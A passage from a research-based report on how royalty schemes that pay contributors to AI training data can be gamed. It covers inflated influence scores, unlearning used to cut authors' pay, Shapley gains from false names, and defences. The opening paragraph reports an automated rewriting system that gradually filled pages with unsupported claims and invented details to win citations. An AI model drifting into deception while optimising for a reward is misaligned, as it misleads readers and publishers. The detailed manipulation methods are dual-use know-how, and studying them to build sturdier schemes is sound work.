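Honest optimisation can also drift into deception as publishers compete. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated five rounds in which an automated system rewrote pages to win citations while the search tool defended against manipulation. The early edits were mild, but the pages gradually accumulated unsupported claims and invented details. The team got better results by also rewarding rewrites that made checkable facts from the original page easier to find. Claims such as "industry-leading" earned no reward if the original page didn't support them.

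These tests apply only to the page. A publisher with an honest page can still commit fraud by using fake accounts to ask questions that lead to it.

### Has anyone faked demand in a real scheme?

There appears to be no public record of anyone faking prompts, crawls or citations to collect money from an AI company's scheme for paying contributors. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the schemes are new and the companies have published little about whom they pay.

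Ocean Protocol, a marketplace for data, expected some publishers to fake demand for their own datasets. It gave tokens to people who backed datasets with high sales, and publishers earned double for backing their own. A publisher could therefore buy their own dataset, get most of the price back as the seller, and collect tokens as well. Ocean called this "wash consume". To prevent it, Ocean's *Volume DF* capped the rewards for most datasets at 0.1% of sales, so $10,000 of fake sales could earn no more than $10. Ocean's *Quickstart* included a step called "Fake-consume data", in the hope that the trick would stop being profitable once everyone knew it. Ocean has since ended these rewards. Its documents don't show how much fake demand there was.

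The evidence of fake activity is better for x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. Public trackers have counted nearly 200 million payments worth $52 million since October 2025. Copper's *Opening bell* reports that wallets paying themselves in a single month accounted for 44% of the total. According to Four Pillars, a filter built by the analytics firm Artemis classed an average of 64% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026 as gamed. Artemis keeps the filter's details secret so that people can't evade it, which also makes the figure hard to check.

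According to TRM Labs, much of the x402 activity in late 2025 looked like speculation in meme tokens. The x402 payments weren't royalties for training data, but a scheme that paid contributors by the number of such transactions would have paid for a lot of fake demand.

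## How can influence scores be pushed up or down?

Contributors whose pay depends on influence can alter the work itself to raise its attribution score, without faking any demand. In experiments with pictures, barely visible changes multiplied a contributor's pay by 1.9 to 6.4. AI companies can exploit the same weakness by adjusting a model so that the works they must pay for score lower.

### Why hard examples get high scores

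The influence function multiplies two gradients and a correction for curvature:

score = g_new × H⁻¹ × g_train

Here g_train is the gradient of the model's error on the training example, and g_new is the gradient of its error on the new output. Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, roughly divides by the curvatures. This version has no minus sign because both gradients are of the error.

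Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, and the training example and the new output both have the gradient (2, 1):

(2 × 2) ÷ 4 + (1 × 1) ÷ 0.5 = 1 + 2 = 3

The second parameter adds more to the score even though its gradients are smaller. Its curvature is low, which means the rest of the training data only weakly constrains it, so one example can move it a long way. An unusual work that depends on such parameters gets a higher score.

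The size of g_train depends on how badly the model does on the training example. This is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple model that sorts examples into classes. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, give its score for two classes, which amounts to:

score = (1 − p_new) × (1 − p_train) × similarity

Each p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The similarity compares the two examples after the correction for curvature, and it is negative if they look alike but have different labels. Take a new example with p = 0.8 and two training examples that both have a similarity of 10. The model is 99% sure of the first and 50% sure of the second:

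0.2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.02

0.2 × 0.50 × 10 = 1.00

The harder example scores 50 times as much. This is partly reasonable, because a model learns little from one more example of something it already knows. But a contributor who can make an ordinary work artificially hard will get the same higher score.

A difficult example scores highly only if its gradient also points in a useful direction. A photo of a cat labelled "dog" has a huge gradient, but it pushes the model away from recognising cats and will probably get a negative score. A contributor who wants more money should therefore keep the correct label and change the picture.

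Large language models show the same tendency. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), which introduces LoGra and tests it on models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, reports that plain influence functions often picked outliers with large gradients as the most valuable training data. Keating and colleagues add that the problem is especially severe for text, because a passage's gradient is a sum over all its tokens.

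### The Outlier and Shadow attacks

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, used this tendency to design two methods for raising a contributor's pay. They assume that an AI company updates its model regularly and keeps most of its old training data, so a contributor can study the current model before submitting works for the next one. The contributor can't see other contributors' data, the model's parameters or anyone's scores, and may make only small changes to real examples. For each test output, the company pays an equal share for each of the 100 training examples with the highest scores.

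The Outlier Attack only requires querying the current model. In one version, the attacker takes a real picture, makes one pixel slightly lighter or darker, and checks the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If that probability has fallen, the attacker keeps the change and moves on to the next pixel. The finished picture looks almost the same to a person but is hard for the model to classify correctly.

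The attacker measures this difficulty on the old model, but the company will calculate the scores on a new model trained on the altered pictures. Wang and colleagues prove that this matters little for simple models. If someone alters k of n training examples, every score shifts in proportion to k/n, so a picture that would score highly on the old model will also score highly on the new one. The proof assumes that the model's error has a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

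The Shadow Attack requires more knowledge, because the attacker must have data similar to the company's and know roughly how the company trains its model. In the experiments, the attacker trained 50 stand-ins for the company's model, called shadow models, and calculated which pixel changes would raise the pictures' average score on them. Repeating the full calculation after each change would have taken too much computing, so the attacker left out the Hessian and didn't retrain the shadow models as the pictures changed. The attack still worked against the company's more elaborate scoring methods.

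The table gives the manipulation gain, which is a contributor's total pay after manipulation divided by its pay when honest. A gain of 1 means the contributor earned nothing extra from the attack.

| Data and model | Scoring method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), logistic regression | Influence function | 4.6 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits (Digits), small neural network | Shapley value | 2.9 | 1.9 | Not tested |
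| Handwritten digits (MNIST), image network | TRAK | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10), ResNet-18 | TRAK | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Shakespeare, small text model (NanoGPT) | TRAK | Not tested | 2.6 | Not tested |

Wang and colleagues report these gains as percentages of the honest pay, so 643.9%, for example, means 6.4 times that pay, or an increase of 544%. In the test that produced this figure, the attacker supplied just under 1% of the pictures, and their share of the money rose from 0.98% to 6.31%. If the company were dividing $10,000, the attacker would get $631 instead of $98.

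The random changes were as large as the deliberate ones, so they show whether any alteration of that size would have had the same effect. They did almost nothing on the handwritten digits, but on the small photos they raised the contributor's share from 0.95% to 1.25%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe all the random results as nearly identical to honest pay. The Outlier Attack's gain of 1.9 is much less impressive when compared with the increase from random changes.

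Keeping the model secret offered little protection. An attacker with full access to the logistic regression model achieved a gain of 6.6, compared with 6.4 for an attacker who could only query it. On the photos, the gains were 2.3 and 1.9. The Shadow Attack also worked when the attacker guessed the model's design wrong and used smaller shadow models, with a gain of 2.1 instead of 2.2. The attacker didn't need to know the scoring method either. In the test with the small neural network, the Outlier Attack gained 1.9 under the Shapley value, 2.4 under the influence function and 2.6 under TRAK.

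Large gains can be misleading if the attacker's honest pay was tiny. In one follow-up test with 16,000 pictures of digits, the Shadow Attack multiplied the attacker's pay by 31, but this raised their share of the money only from 0.02% to 0.62%, about the same as the share of the pictures they had supplied. A test on 60,000 photos is stronger evidence, because the attacker altered only 100 of them, or 0.17%, and received 1.81% of the money with the Shadow Attack and 0.56% with the Outlier Attack.

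### Text, music and memorisation

The text attack is closer to what a writer might try. The attacker altered 20 of 6,274 passages by finding the 15 characters that mattered most for predicting what came next and replacing them with ones that made the prediction worse. This raised the attacker's share from 0.35% to 0.92%. With more training data, the gains were 4.0 and 7.4.

These changes are harder to hide than a few altered pixels. The model processed 64 characters at a time, so if each altered passage was that long, nearly a quarter of its characters were changed. A spelling checker would probably flag them. The effect was also less consistent than with pictures. The attacker won more places in the top 100 for 39% of test outputs, the same number for 46%, and fewer for 15%.

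Musicians may have subtler ways to change their scores. *Investigating Domain-Specific Attacks on Data Attribution* (2026), a student project, studied models that compose music as written notes instead of audio. Its adviser was Jiaqi Ma, who worked on both the Outlier Attack and the royalty proposal by Deng and colleagues. The project found that simple strategies based on chords, short recurring themes and arpeggios (chords played one note at a time) can shift attribution scores. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. If it is large enough to matter, a composer could raise a score without any software, and the result would still sound like music.

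Some data markets could instead pay for memorisation, which rewards hard examples by design. A training example's memorisation score is the probability that a model gets it right after training on it, minus the probability that it does so without training on it. If a model recognises an ordinary photo of a cat 95% of the time without training on it and 99% of the time after, the photo scores 0.04. If a very strange photo of a cat goes from 10% to 90%, it scores 0.80.

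*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) describes a way to exploit this that takes little computation. The seller treats a picture as a table of numbers and submits its pseudoinverse, which extends the idea of 1/x to tables. When x is near zero, a small change in x changes 1/x a lot. For example, 1/x falls from 100 to 50 as x goes from 0.01 to 0.02. The pseudoinverse is similarly unstable, and a model can get the resulting pictures right only by memorising them. The seller doesn't need to know the scoring method or anything about the rest of the data. However, the pseudoinverse of a photo generally won't look like the photo, so this attack should be easier to catch than one that changes pixels slightly.

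### When contributors train the model together

Some contributors, such as hospitals with patient records, can't hand over their data but may still want to train a shared model. They can use federated learning, in which a server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server averages these changes and starts another round. A version of the Shapley value can then score each participant by how much its changes improved the model's accuracy.

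*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant can raise this score with invented data. Ten participants each held about 3,000 images from only some of the classes the model had to recognise. The attacker used an image generator to make a small batch of pictures from classes its own data lacked or barely covered. In every round, it adjusted the batch so that training on it would move the model in the same direction as the previous round, and by a normal amount. It then trained on the real and invented pictures together.

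The attacker was the participant with the lowest score when everyone was honest. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, the attacker moved from tenth place to somewhere between second and seventh. In the most successful case, its share of the total score rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. Participants that already ranked near the top gained little, because they had fewer gaps to fill.

Gao and colleagues stress that the attack leaves the shared model about as accurate as before, but in their own results accuracy fell in six of the nine cases, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and rose in the other three, by up to 7.1. Where it rose, the higher score isn't obviously wrong, since the Shapley value is supposed to reward changes that improve the model. The attacker is still being dishonest about where the images came from. A scheme meant to pay a hospital for records of rare diseases would instead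 pay for images the hospital had made up.

The attacks by Wang and colleagues worked much less well here. An attacker that started in second place ended up third with the Shadow Attack, fifth with the Outlier Attack, and first with the new attack. Altered pictures affect the score only through the participant's overall changes to the model, and averaging dilutes their effect. An attack that works under one scoring method may therefore lose the attacker money under another.

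### How an AI company can lower the scores

Even when an independent attributor calculates the scores, an AI company can lower them by changing how it finishes training the model. Keating and colleagues combine two techniques that companies already use. The first is fine-tuning, or further training, on the authors' books, which reduces the model's errors on them and so shrinks their gradients. The second is unlearning, or training in reverse, on books the company doesn't have to pay for. This makes the model worse at those books, so their gradients grow. The free books then take more of the places that earn money under a top-k rule.

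In the formula for logistic regression, the effect comes from the factor 1 − p_train. Suppose p_train starts at 0.9 for both an author's book and a free book. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.95 for the author's book, the factor halves from 0.1 to 0.05. If unlearning lowers it to 0.6 for the free book, the factor quadruples to 0.4. Although the text of both books is unchanged, the free book now scores eight times as high as the author's.

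The team tested this on a small language model that predicts one character at a time, trained on 20 popular books that are out of copyright. The team treated 15 of the books as belonging to authors and five as free, and repeated the test with five different divisions. After each kind of extra training, the model continued 200 excerpts from the books, and the attributor calculated influence scores at five points in each continuation. GPT-4o then judged which of the 20 books each continuation sounded like.

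| Version of the model | Authors' share of each $1 under TRAK | Under LoGra | Next characters predicted correctly in the authors' books | Continuations matched to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Fine-tuning and strong unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

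Under the original model, the authors' share of the money was about the same as their share of the books. With strong unlearning, their share of the money fell by almost two-thirds under TRAK and by a sixth under LoGra. The worst-hit author's pay fell from 13 cents to 1 cent under TRAK. The company could do this without knowing which scoring method the attributor would use.

The company could also target one author. The team trained another small model on only two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, then fine-tuned it on *Star Wars* and made it unlearn *Romeo and Juliet*. When the model wrote about Luke and the Death Star, George Lucas's share under TRAK fell from 45 cents to 10 cents.

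Keating and colleagues argue that the company keeps the value of the authors' work while paying less for it. The last two columns of the table give mixed evidence for this. GPT-4o matched more of the model's continuations to the right book after every version of the attack, but the model became much worse at predicting text from those books. After strong unlearning, it got 52% of characters wrong, up from 32%.

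The prediction test is a better guide to whether the model is still useful than the recognition test, in which GPT-4o only had to name the book that a passage resembled. A model could pass the recognition test by repeating "Holmes" and "Watson" in broken sentences. The team suspects that fine-tuning made the model fit the authors' training passages too closely, which would explain why its continuations became easier to recognise while its predictions on passages outside the training data got worse. The experiment shows that a company can shift payments, but not that it can do so without damaging its product.

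Whether unlearning is worth the damage to the model depends on the size of the royalty. Suppose a company pays 10% of its revenue into a pool. At the original TRAK share, authors receive 7.2% of its revenue. Strong unlearning cuts that to 2.6%, so the company keeps 97.4% instead of 92.8%. If its other costs stay the same, it gains only if the worse model reduces its revenue by less than about 4.7%. Under LoGra, the limit is about 1.3%. A model that makes 60% more mistakes would probably reduce revenue by more than that.

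Fine-tuning alone is harder to dismiss. It cut the authors' share by 9% under TRAK and 7% under LoGra, and companies often fine-tune on material they have licensed. If they can do so without fitting the training passages too closely, they might improve the product and pay less. Fine-tuning is also easier to defend than unlearning, since a company would struggle to explain why it wanted its model to forget *Pride and Prejudice*.

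### Raising the scores of chosen works

Whoever trains the model may also want some scores to rise, for instance because they have made a deal with a contributor. Yadav and colleagues tested this with logistic regression models that classify photos. They searched for parameters close to the original ones that would give a chosen training photo the highest score. They tried 50 photos from each of three datasets and accepted only models that lost no more than three percentage points of accuracy. The search succeeded for 64%, 88% and 74% of the photos in the three datasets, respectively.

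The trainer can push influence scores up or down because many different models can do a job about equally well while relying on different training examples. The trainer can choose among these models without noticeably changing performance.

Yadav and colleagues also tried giving the chosen photo more weight in training, but this never moved a photo into first place. In an experiment by Keating and colleagues, a lower weight raised scores. Both results fit the explanation based on gradients, because a model trained harder on an example fits it better, so the example produces a smaller gradient.

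Some training examples can't be made to rank first in influence, whatever the trainer does. Yadav and colleagues prove this with two training examples. For every possible set of model parameters, the first has a positive influence score on a test example and the second has a negative one, so the second can never rank first.

A dishonest attributor might instead leave the model alone and make up the scores. Yadav and colleagues show how an auditor could catch this. For a fixed model, a training example's score is the same weighted sum of the numbers in g_new for every test example. In a model with two parameters, if the training example scores 5 when g_new is (1, 0) and 2 when it is (0, 1), it must score 7 when g_new is (1, 1). An auditor who can choose test examples and calculate their gradients can check whether the reported scores follow this pattern. The check takes about as many test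 examples as the model has parameters, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. A method that compresses gradients would need fewer. The check also can't catch an altered model, because the scores calculated from that model are genuine.

### Would the attacks work on large models?

Nobody in these experiments attacked a model of commercial size. Keating and colleagues used a language model with about 11 million parameters, roughly 700 times fewer than the largest model on which Choe and colleagues ran LoGra. Keating and colleagues say they are working on tests with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters.

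The underlying weakness seems to exist in models with billions of parameters, since Choe and colleagues found outliers with large gradients at the top of the rankings. Those outliers were already in the data, though, and it is still unclear how easily a contributor could create one on purpose or how much money it would earn.

The Shadow Attack looks impractical against the largest models because few contributors could afford to train even one stand-in model. The Outlier Attack is more realistic, but the text version requires knowing the probability the model assigns to a given passage, which a company can refuse to reveal. An attacker could instead measure it on a freely available model and hope that the company's model also assigns low probability to the same passages.

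The scoring method also matters. Choe and colleagues could run LoGra on models with billions of parameters, but not TRAK, which needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor has. Under LoGra, authors lost 17% of their share instead of 62.5%. The smaller loss is therefore more relevant to a company with a large model, although it too comes from a single small model.

A few altered works could affect influence scores even if the model trained on trillions of tokens, because a payment scheme may compare far fewer works than the model trained on. Choe and colleagues needed 3.5 terabytes to store the compressed gradients for a billion tokens. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would take 52,500 terabytes. A company could avoid most of this storage by scoring only the works it has agreed to pay for, and an attacker would then compete with far fewer works.

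Language models now learn partly from text they generate themselves, so a song or book can affect a model both directly and by changing the text it later generates and trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves that records of such training aren't enough, in general, to work out how much one item contributed, though they are in some special cases. An attributor that can't establish the true contribution will have trouble telling whether somebody has manipulated the score.

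The bias towards hard examples therefore probably carries over to large models, but these experiments don't show how large the gains and losses would be.

### Defences and sturdier scores

Wang and colleagues tested two defences against their attacks. In the first, the company also trained on cropped, rotated or otherwise altered versions of every picture. For logistic regression, this reduced the Shadow Attack's gain from 4.6 to 2.1 and the Outlier Attack's from 6.4 to 2.9. For the other two models, it made the attacks more effective. On the small photos, the Shadow Attack's gain rose from 2.2 to 8.2.

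In the second defence, the company paid only for test pictures that the model classified correctly. The gains still ranged from 2.1 to 8.4, and five of the six were higher than without the defence.

Gao and colleagues tried a standard defence for federated learning, in which the server discards changes that differ too much from everyone else's. It correctly identified the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten participants at random. The attacker had designed its changes to look normal, so the server mostly discarded changes from honest participants.

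To catch companies that alter their models, Yadav and colleagues suggest having them prove cryptographically that they followed their stated training procedure. This could expose secret changes to the parameters, but it wouldn't stop a company that openly included fine-tuning and unlearning in the procedure. They also suggest checking that the model's error is at a minimum, which is an assumption of the influence function. Developers often stop training large models before that point, so an honest company could fail this test.

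Another approach is to change the score so that making a gradient larger doesn't raise it. Choe and colleagues used a method called l-RelatIF, which divides each example's score by a measure of its influence on itself. If a contributor doubles the gradient without changing its direction, the original score and the divisor both double, so the contributor gains nothing. Wang and colleagues didn't test their attacks against this method. It should weaken the Outlier Attack in particular, but an attacker could still try to change the gradient's direction, as the attack on federated learning does. The method would also reduce the pay of honest contributors whose unusual works had a large effect on what the model learned.

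*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) keeps the TRAK scores but calculates how far each could move if the training data changed slightly. Suppose three songs score 8, 4 and 3, and each score could move by up to 1. The first song would still beat the second, because its score can't fall below 7 and the second's can't rise above 5. But the second and third could swap places. A payer could trust that the first song ranks above the second, and treat the second and third as tied.

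Using an ordinary measure of how much the data has changed, Li and colleagues couldn't guarantee the order of any two influence scores on a set of 50,000 small photos, because the scores might have moved far enough to swap. When they switched to a measure based on how the model represents the photos, they could guarantee 68.7% of comparisons.

That improvement is less useful against cheating than it sounds. The guarantee covers only small changes, and the new measure counts a change as large if it affects features that vary little across the training data. TRAK is most sensitive to those features, so an attacker has good reason to target them. A few altered pixels that look trivial to a person could fall outside the guarantee. The test was also easy, since the team trained only the model's last layer, which has 5,130 parameters.

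Li and colleagues also used an example's influence on itself to flag suspicious data. They gave 5,000 of the 50,000 photos wrong labels. The 20% of photos with the most influence on themselves (10,000 photos) included 94.1% of the wrongly labelled ones. They also included about 5,300 correctly labelled photos, or 12% of all those with correct labels. The method might miss more of the pictures from an Outlier Attack, which have correct labels and start out as ordinary photos. In a music catalogue, it would probably also flag musicians who sound like nobody else.

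Any such defence has a limit, because Do and colleagues prove that if a model is accurate enough, a seller can always find new examples with high memorisation scores. A company can avoid this by accepting a less accurate model or by using a training method that limits how much any one example can change the result. Companies use such methods to protect privacy. But if no single work can change the model much, the differences in influence that the scheme is supposed to pay for also become very small.

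## What can a contributor gain from copies and false identities?

Contributors can also raise their pay without altering their works, by submitting the same work again under a second name or dividing a catalogue among several names. The Shapley value is meant to divide money fairly between contributors, but it can reward both tricks. In the simplest cases, one false name raises a contributor's share from a half to two-thirds.

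### How a second name raises Shapley pay

The Shapley value is an average over all joining orders. As a formula, contributor i receives:

pay = sum over all groups S of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of contributors, S is any group of them without i, s is the size of S, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on the data from S. The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the given number, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which the members of S, and no one else, come before i.

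Suppose Ann and Ben hold the same data, and a model trained on it is worth $1. Ann adds $1 if she joins first and nothing if she joins second:

[0! × 1! ÷ 2!] × $1 + [1! × 0! ÷ 2!] × $0 = $0.50

Ben also gets 50 cents. Ann then enters a copy under a second name, which makes three names. Each name adds $1 only if it joins before the other two:

[0! × 2! ÷ 3!] × $1 = $0.33

Ann collects this twice and gets 67 cents. Ben's pay falls to 33 cents, although his data and the model have not changed.

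Splitting a dataset has the same effect when the data is valuable only in combination. Suppose Ann holds English texts, Ben holds the French translations, and a translation model worth $1 needs both. Whoever joins second completes the set, so each gets 50 cents on average over the two possible orders. Ann then splits her texts between two names. If the model is useless without both her parts and Ben's translations, the last name to join gets all the credit. Each of the three names is last in a third of the orders, so Ann's two names again collect 67 cents in total.

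For cases like the translation model, Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give a general formula for the manipulation gain:

gain = n × k ÷ (n + k − 1)

If all n contributors are honest, each gets 1/n of the money. If one of them uses k names, that contributor gets k/(n + k − 1). The same arithmetic applies if all n contributors hold identical data. With two contributors, a cheat using two names gets 4/3 of an honest share. With ten contributors, a cheat using three names gets 2.5 times an honest share. In a very large group, the ratio approaches k, so a cheat with three names earns almost three times as much.

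The formula assumes that names are free. Suppose ten contributors with the same data share $10,000, so each gets $1,000 if all are honest. If one of them cheats by adding a second name, that name brings in another $818, and a third brings in $682. If each extra name costs $100 to set up, the cheat profits most by stopping at 21 names, which together collect $7,000 before setup costs. An extra name would have to cost more than $818 to make even the first false one unprofitable.

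### How much can copying earn?

Most data falls between these extremes, because a new dataset usually overlaps partly with what others have supplied. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies data with diminishing returns, where a dataset adds less to a large pool than to a small one. It also assumes that a copy adds nothing if the original is already in the pool.

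Under these assumptions, they proved that copying never lowers a contributor's total Shapley pay. Each copy raises the total towards what the data would be worth on its own, and the first copy raises it the most.

In their example, there are three contributors. One of them adds $3 to an empty pool, an average of $2 to a pool with one other dataset, and $1 to a pool with both. The Shapley value gives these amounts equal weight:

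($3 + $2 + $1) ÷ 3 = $2

With one copy under a second name, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6:

$3 × 1/2 + $2 × 1/3 + $1 × 1/6 = $2.33

Ten names would bring in $2.82, and no number of names could bring in more than $3.

The weights shift because only the first copy to join adds anything. With more copies, one is likely to join earlier, when the pool is still small and the data adds the most. A contributor whose data overlaps with nobody else's gains nothing from copying, because its data adds the same amount whenever it joins. Copying pays best for common material. If 50 websites hold the same news report and each enters it once, each gets 2% of its value. If one of them enters it under 50 names instead, that website gets just over half.

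Han and colleagues tested the theory on records of forest types and two collections of small photos, with three to five honest contributors and one who copied. The copier's share of the money rose in every setting. The tests also supported the two assumptions, since datasets added less on average to larger groups and copies added almost nothing.

Slightly altering each copy might get it past a duplicate filter, but it adds little to the contributor's pay. If each altered copy adds at most 1 cent to the value of a pool that already contains another version, ten versions can earn at most 10 cents more than ten exact copies.

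A top-k rule based on attribution scores may be even easier to exploit. In the invented example at the start, four songs scored 8, 4, 3 and 2, and the top three shared $1.65 equally. Identical songs would change the model in the same way, so they get identical scores. If the owner of the top-scoring song submits it under three names, the copies take all three places and collect $1.65 instead of 55 cents. Their scores might fall somewhat, because training on a song three times shrinks its gradient, but the copies would keep all three places unless their scores fell from 8 to below 4.

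### Splitting a catalogue among shell companies

To save computation, a payment scheme may calculate Shapley values for whole collections instead of single songs or pictures. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that a contributor can exploit this by dividing its collection among companies it secretly controls, which they call a shell company attack.

For example, suppose Ann has two songs and Ben has one. The songs are equally useful, and a model is worth $8 if it is trained on one song, $12 if trained on two, and $14 if trained on all three. If Ann joins first, she adds $12. If she joins second, she adds $14 − $8 = $6. She gets the average, $9, and Ben gets $5. If Ann puts her songs under two names, there are three equal contributors, and each gets a third of the $14. Ann now gets $9.33 and Ben gets $4.67.

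Lee and colleagues proved that splitting a collection raises its expected pay when the average value U of a model trained on s items meets this condition:

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

This means each new item adds less benefit than the one before, but the drop gets smaller each time. In the example, the three songs add $8, $4 and $2. The benefit falls by $4 and then by $2, so the condition holds. Machine learning often follows this pattern as a model receives more data of the same kind.

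The team tested the attack on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after training it further on 30 pictures of each of four brands' logos. Each brand's share depended on how much its pictures helped the model produce a given set of logos. The team then split Google's set of pictures into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. Both brands' shares rose, and each received more than Vodafone even for pictures made with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

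To remedy this, Lee and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for each item and add up the values for each owner. In the example, each song earns $4.67, so Ann gets $9.33 whether she uses one name or two. In the logo test, the shares stayed about the same after the split.

They proved that this is the only rule that meets five requirements:

- useless data earns nothing
- equally useful collections of the same size earn the same
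- if revenue comes from several sources, the payments for each source add up
- the payments use up all the money
- a collection's pay doesn't depend on how other people group their data.

The last requirement also matters when nobody cheats. In a test with the records of 442 diabetes patients, the team measured how much each age group's data helped predict the course of the disease. When each group counted as one contributor, the young, middle-aged and old patients each ranked first under at least one way of grouping the records. When the values of individual patients were added up instead, the young patients always ranked first. A music scheme that pays by group would have the same problem when choosing whether to count artists, albums or record labels as contributors.

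Summing individual values requires many evaluations, each of which normally means training a model. The team found a shortcut that makes the number of evaluations grow only slightly faster than the number of items, instead of with the square of that number. But a catalogue of 28,000 songs could still require tens of thousands of evaluations.

Contributors can also cheat under this remedy by changing what counts as an item. The proof assumes that the works stay the same, but a composer could upload one long piece as ten tracks. The remedy doesn't stop copying either, because each copy is another item with its own value. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, but they call defending against people who copy others' data an open problem.

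### Can a fair rule ignore false names?

Burnat and Davidson proved that no payment rule can always give every reported name its exact Shapley value and also prevent contributors from gaining by using false names. The translation example is enough to prove this. When Ann and Ben are honest, exact Shapley payment must give Ann half the money. If the company instead sees three equally necessary names, it must give each a third, so Ann receives two thirds if she controls two of them.

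The theorem applies only when the company pays according to the names it receives and has no other information about who owns the data. A company that knows two names belong to Ann can treat them as one contributor and pay her the original half. The theorem also doesn't rule out payment methods that don't use exact Shapley values.

### What the Banzhaf value costs

The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. It gives equal weight to every group that the other contributors could form:

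pay = [1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹] × sum over all groups S of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The "raw" Banzhaf value is this formula's result without rescaling. In Han and colleagues' example, the contributor would receive $2 when honest, the same as under the Shapley value. The total stays at $2 with two names, then falls to $1.50 with three and $1 with four. In general, using k names multiplies the honest pay by k ÷ 2ᵏ⁻¹, so extra names never increase the total. Burnat and Davidson get the same factor for splitting a dataset when the model needs everyone's data.

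The disadvantage is that raw Banzhaf payments usually don't add up to the money available. Suppose ten people hold the same data, worth $1. Each person adds value only to the empty group, which is one of the 512 groups the other nine could form, so each earns about 0.2 cents and all ten together get about 2 cents. Payments can also exceed the money available. If a model worth $1 needs any two of three datasets, each dataset earns 50 cents, and the company owes $1.50.

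A company could scale the payments so that they add up to $1, but this can bring the original problem back. Ten identical contributors would each get 10 cents. If one of them used three names, there would be 12 equal names, and that contributor would collect 25 cents. This is 2.5 times the honest payment, the same gain as under the Shapley value.

If the company leaves the payments unscaled and keeps the difference, it has its own reason to invent contributors. Two more copies of the data, whoever enters them, would cut each of the ten honest holders' pay by three-quarters.

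Lee and colleagues also object that people can profit without contributing any data of their own. Suppose Ann is the only owner of data worth $1, so she earns the full dollar. If Carl copies it and enters the copy under his name, the raw Banzhaf value gives them 50 cents each, so Carl takes half of Ann's money. A second copy wouldn't earn him any more.

Han and colleagues also designed a "Robust Shapley value", which keeps the Shapley formula but reduces the weight of smaller groups. In the example with contributions of $3, $2 and $1, it pays $1.50 for an honest submission and $1.33 after one copy, so copying loses money. But the honest contributor also receives 50 cents less than under the ordinary Shapley value.

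### Paying for clusters of similar data

Burnat and Davidson propose to keep the Shapley value but apply it to clusters of similar data instead of to names. The company compares all the submissions and links those that look like copies or come from the same source. All submissions connected by these links form one cluster. The company chooses a representative version of each cluster, so that ten copies count as one in the valuation. It then calculates each cluster's Shapley value and divides that amount among the names inside.

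If a contributor's copies and false identities all fall in the contributor's original cluster, the cluster's value doesn't change. The contributor then gains nothing, as long as their combined share of that value also stays the same.

That second condition is hard to meet. In the first example, Ann's and Ben's data are identical, so both belong in one cluster worth $1. If the company divides the dollar equally among the names, Ann's two names still get 67 cents together. Two identical submissions from Ann look the same as one from Ann and one from somebody else. The company needs other evidence, such as a bank account or a licence, to tell whether they have the same owner.

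The team tested the rule in a simulated data market with eight contributors, who each had 60 invented examples. The company trained a simple model to sort the examples into four classes, and payments depended on the model's accuracy. The team repeated each test 50 times and calculated the manipulation gain under several payment rules.

| Payment rule | Copies under false names | Clean split into three names |
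|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per name | 2.39 | 2.40 |
| Equal pay per example | 1.77 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value of each name | 1.74 | 1.60 |
| Raw Banzhaf value of each name | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Shapley value of each cluster, using similarity | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Shapley value of each cluster, with owners known | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Clustering by similarity removed the profit from copying. Where an honest contributor would have earned $1,000, one who submitted copies would have earned $1,740 under the ordinary Shapley value but only $960 under the cluster rule. Slightly altered copies gave the same results as exact ones.

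Clustering did not reduce the gain from a clean split, in which a contributor divides different examples among false identities without copying any. The pieces aren't especially similar, so the company has no reason to link them. Tags that recorded where each example came from didn't help either, because different examples had different tags. Only the version that used the true owner of each example brought the gain down to 1.

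The simulated gain from splitting was also smaller than the general formula suggests. For eight contributors and three names, nk ÷ (n + k − 1) gives a factor of 2.4, but the simulation gave 1.60. The formula is more useful for showing the risk in extreme cases than for forecasting what a cheat would earn, because it describes data that is either worthless unless every piece is present or completely interchangeable, and the simulated data was neither.

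### When the company links the wrong people

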